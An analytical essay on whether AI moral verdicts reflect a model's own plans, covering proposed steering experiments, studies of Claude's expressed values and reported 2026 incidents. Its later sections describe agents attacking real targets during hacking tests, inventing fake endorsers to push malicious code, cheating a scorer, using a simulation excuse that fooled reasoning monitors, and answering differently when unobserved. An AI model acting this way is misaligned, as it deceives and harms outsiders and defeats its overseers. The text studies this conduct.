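Suppose a model calls it wrong to read a partner's private messages, estimates that most people agree, and declines to search the partner's mailbox when a user asks. Researchers could steer the model's own stance on reading such messages and, separately, its estimate of what most people think. After each change, they would ask for a verdict and, in another session, give the model access to the mailbox. The table shows the results we would expect.

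| What researchers change | The verdict expresses the model's own plan | The verdict expresses a conformist's plan | The verdict reports majority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own stance, toward "fine" | Verdict becomes "fine", and the model snoops more | The same | Verdict stays "wrong", whatever happens to the conduct |
| Estimate of other people's attitudes, toward "fine" | Verdict and conduct stay the same | Verdict becomes "fine", and the model snoops more | Verdict becomes "fine", but the conduct needn't change |

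To find the two directions, researchers need split cases, in which the model's verdict differs from its estimate of majority opinion. The verdict and the estimate can each be "wrong" or "fine", and researchers might collect 100 cases of each of the four combinations. They would find the stance direction by subtracting the average activations for the 200 cases with a "fine" verdict from the average for the 200 with a "wrong" verdict. Each average includes 100 cases with each estimate, so the effect of the estimate should roughly cancel out. Sorting the same 400 cases by the estimate instead would give the other direction. Without split cases, both ways of sorting would produce the same groups, so the two directions would be identical.

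The researchers would also have to check that they had changed what they meant to change. After they steer the stance, the model should still give the same estimate of public opinion and still recognize the mailbox as the partner's. Adding a random vector of the same size should have little effect. Because models have a separate direction for refusal, some of the tasks should require the model to act on its stance, for example by warning somebody, so that the researchers don't mistake a general reluctance to help for a moral stance.

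Nobody seems to have published this experiment, though unpublished or little-noticed attempts may exist. Researchers have done parts of it. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models separately whether reporting someone's misconduct is right, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would. These are the right distinctions, but the study draws them through different questions instead of steering, and "Do you report?" elicits a stated intention, not an action. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained probes on a small model's activations to estimate how likely a belief was from a particular agent's perspective. It studied ordinary beliefs, not moral attitudes, but it suggests that researchers could find a direction in a model's activations for what other people think.

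The finding about emotions suggests how the experiment might fail. If a model represents "wrong" the same way in its own judgments and in other people's, steering that representation will change both its verdict and its estimate of people's attitudes. This wouldn't show that the verdict reports those attitudes, since a person can use one concept of wrongness both to condemn an act and to say that her neighbors condemn it. The researchers would then have to find how the model tracks whose judgment it is, and change that instead.

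Even if the experiment worked, the model might be reporting the attitudes of a narrower group, such as its developer's raters. Researchers could test this by finding another direction, one that represents the model's estimate of what its developer approves of, and steering along it. If this changed the model's verdict but not its conduct, the verdict would be a report about the developer. If it changed both, the model would have a plan to do whatever its developer approves of.

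## Observation of deployed models and their published values

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the situation and could vary one part of it at a time. Developers can also look at what models say to ordinary users, and in 2026 several organizations had to investigate agents that had attacked outsiders during tests. Such observations can cover far more conversations than an experiment, and some involve real targets, but it is harder to tell from them why a model acted as it did.

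### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during a week in February 2025. They set aside the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model read each conversation and list the values Claude had shown in it. Human reviewers found that the listed values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

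The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that seemed to influence a reply. If a user complains that his job doesn't match his role and Claude suggests that he try to reshape the role, the label might be "personal agency". If Claude instead suggests using the job to build new skills, the label might be "professional growth". This method produced 3,307 distinct values. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4% of the conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Others were specific to particular subjects, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships.

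A Claude model also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. The last column of the table gives the shares recalculated for only the conversations in which the user expressed a value.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of the 308,210 conversations | Share where the user expressed a value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
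| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

When users expressed values, Claude supported those values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve. The exact shares depend on the instructions given to the labeling model. That model found user values in 64.3% of conversations when it classified Claude's responses to them, but in only 45.1% when the researchers asked it to list the values that users stated explicitly.

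In supportive conversations, Claude expressed the same value as the user 20.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this mirroring is appropriate or sycophantic. We would also expect it from a detached adviser, like the Catholic expert on Rabbinical law who gives advice under that law without accepting it, so Claude's agreement with a user is weak evidence about any values of its own.

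Strong resistance is more informative because a refusal is an action as well as a statement. It mostly occurred when users wanted harmful or unethical content and expressed values such as "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism". Claude was more likely to state its ethical values outright when it resisted. But most people would disapprove of such requests too, and many of the requests probably violated Anthropic's usage policy, so the study can't show whether Claude refused because of a plan of its own, deference to public opinion, or a trained habit.

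Claude mostly expresses the other values in words and can't act on them. It can't keep healthy boundaries with a partner, for example, because it has none. The method also counts a value as Claude's whenever Claude helps a user pursue that value, so "helpfulness" could be expected to come first. And because the privacy tool reports only totals, the researchers couldn't follow individual conversations to see whether Claude acted on a value it had expressed earlier.

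Honesty is different because a model can violate it just by talking. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a sample of one million conversations, and examines how often Claude gave excessive praise or validation on different topics. If Claude says that it values candor and then praises a user's reckless plan to quit her job, its conduct conflicts with its stated value within one conversation. Researchers could look for such conflicts in ordinary use without giving the model any tools.

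Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, extends the earlier study to three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers grouped the 3,307 values into 339 and had Claude check for each of them in 309,815 conversations. From the values that tended to occur together, they derived four scales, including one from warmth to rigor and another from deference to caution. The four scales captured only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

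After controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values, the researchers found small but detectable differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations more deferential than average, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations more cautious. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

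Claude also expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigor in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of how good it is. If Claude's moral verdicts varied in the same way, that would be a problem for the plan reading, because whether an act is permissible doesn't usually depend on the language of the question. But the study measured which values Claude emphasized, not its verdicts on particular acts, and those could be the same across languages even when the emphasis differs.

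### What developers want a model to say

Developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These are evidence of what developers intend, not of what underlies a model's verdicts.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the document as 84 pages long and written primarily for Claude. Anthropic generally favors cultivating good judgment in a model over giving it clear rules and decision procedures.

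In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that Claude, like people, can be ethical without first resolving difficult philosophical questions. People can make moral judgments without knowing whether expressivism is true, so Anthropic can also leave open whether Claude's verdicts express plans or report human attitudes. But Anthropic emphasizes practice, so even perfectly accurate reports of human morality wouldn't be enough if Claude ignored that morality while working.

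In the same passage, Anthropic says it prioritizes safety over Claude's ethics mainly because it worries that its efforts to give Claude good enough values will fail. The company evidently doesn't regard the document as a reliable description of Claude's current values.

On divisive moral and political questions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information and not to volunteer its own opinion. If a user asks, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one, as a doctor or a judge might. This guidance presupposes that there is an opinion to withhold. It also limits what we can learn from ordinary conversations. If Claude follows the guidance, it will say least about its own verdicts on questions where people disagree, and those are the most likely to produce informative split cases.

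Anthropic describes the constitution as a document that "both expresses and shapes who Claude is". It could shape Claude's character at one time, by giving it values that come from Anthropic, and at another time express values Claude already has. Asking Claude whether it endorses the constitution wouldn't settle whether the values are its own. Anthropic accepts that training on the document influences Claude's answer, so it doesn't treat the answer as strong evidence that it got the document right.

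OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a formal framework for model behavior and describes the need for a public account of how AI systems should behave. A company could use the same language about a machine with no inner states, so it doesn't imply that the model has values of its own.

The Spec is also more explicit about rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the same blogger, lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including not lying, not being sycophantic, assuming an objective point of view, and presenting perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum. The last rule requires something very like detached verdicts. If a user asks for the case for vegetarianism and then the case against it, a model that follows this rule will make both cases, and neither argument need express a plan.

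OpenAI assigns each rule a level of authority. The rules about objectivity and lying are at the user level, so a user can set them aside, for instance by asking for a one-sided essay or a story with a deceitful narrator. These rules could still be part of a plan, since a plan can allow exceptions. Most people who plan not to read private letters, for example, would read one if its owner asked them to.

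A developer can also test how well its models follow the document it publishes. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it reported that its models adhered to the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, but still had room to improve. An adherence score doesn't show whether a model treats a departure from the Spec as its own lapse.

### Agents that attacked real targets

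In the summer of 2026, agents in several tests of hacking ability attacked systems or people outside the test. The evaluators had given the agents a puzzle, typically finding a hidden piece of data on a practice network, and had removed safeguards that protect the public versions of the models.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

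AISI hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to think the puzzle had no legitimate solution. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that its targets were real.

Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which the agent plans to delay a fake endorsement so that the endorsement will look independent. The agent was considering whether the deception would work, not whether it was allowed. The plan suggests that the agent expected people to object, but it could have expected this just from knowing what people disapprove of, so the concealment doesn't show that the agent itself judged the deception wrong.

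In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic looked more closely at what its models had written about their situation. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. The prompts didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 realized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's system and the name matched the fictional target's. When researchers reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits a plan not to attack anyone without permission, combined with a false belief about permission. Similarly, a woman who opens a letter because she wrongly thinks it is addressed to her hasn't abandoned her plan to leave other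 people's mail alone. Opus 4.7 was still careless, because it almost never questioned its assumption.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and if it believed this, its attack wouldn't have contradicted a plan not to harm real people. But when Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. When the researchers made it clearer that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

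Mythos 5's talk of a simulation therefore seems to have served as an excuse. As with the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on constitutions, the excuse is weak evidence that Mythos 5 had some norm against what it did. But any such norm had little effect on its conduct, since a poor excuse was enough to override it.

An internal research model also decided that it was in a simulation, after long and poorly interpreted tests. It later realized its mistake and immediately stopped the attack it was carrying out. On its own, this transcript would look like good evidence for a plan, since the model changed its conduct appropriately after its belief changed. But when Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually continued its attack, so the original outcome may have been luck, which nobody could have discovered from a single run.

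In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had been using a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Within four hours they had developed a universal way to cheat on their test, and then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it.

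METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives examples of agents that joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks. These agents can't have joined because they believed they had permission. But "out of scope" describes the limits of an assignment, and an agent can notice a limit without accepting it, as the anthropologist does. At least one other agent reasoned that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, and it did, although a single case doesn't show that this verdict kept it away.

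### Asking the models about what they did

We would need to know whether the same models call such acts wrong before we could count these incidents as conflicts between their verdicts and their conduct. The recorded reasoning is mostly about whether the target was real or in scope.

Anthropic mentions a closer case for comparison. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then fixed prices and rationalized it. This kind of mismatch between verdict and action counts against the plan reading, but a single lapse is compatible with having a plan.

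Anthropic also questioned the models about the incidents afterwards. Mythos 5 was inconsistent about admitting that its actions might have had real consequences. It was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. It may adjust its moral verdicts to its audience too, so we should be cautious about them. The internal research model, by contrast, was willing to acknowledge its biased reasoning.

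In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. To interpret these rates, it would help to ask the same models, in separate conversations, whether it is wrong to attack a system that is probably simulated but might be real. A model that said such an attack was fine would be acting on its verdict, even if that verdict was bad.

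### Access and independence

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic could correct itself because it could rerun the models and examine their internal activity, which weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. An outsider with only the transcripts would have had to rely on the model's words.

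Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe as the four. Such behavior seems to be rare in Anthropic's records. But many of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity or reason to attack anyone, so we can't infer from the search how often it would do so if it had both. The reviewer was also a model, and could be misled. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted that model's claim that nothing was real.

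Most of this evidence comes from organizations with a stake in what it shows. Anthropic studied its own models' values and incidents, and AISI investigated a test it had set up. The Hugging Face investigation was more independent, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI redacted some quantitative details. The investigators couldn't query the model that was mainly responsible, and they had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts. Anthropic has since agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents, with access to transcripts and employees.

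The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers examine the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives. Transcripts can suggest a motive, but to test it, researchers would have to change what the agent believed or valued and run the agent again. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently do this in the Hugging Face case, because the company has deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.
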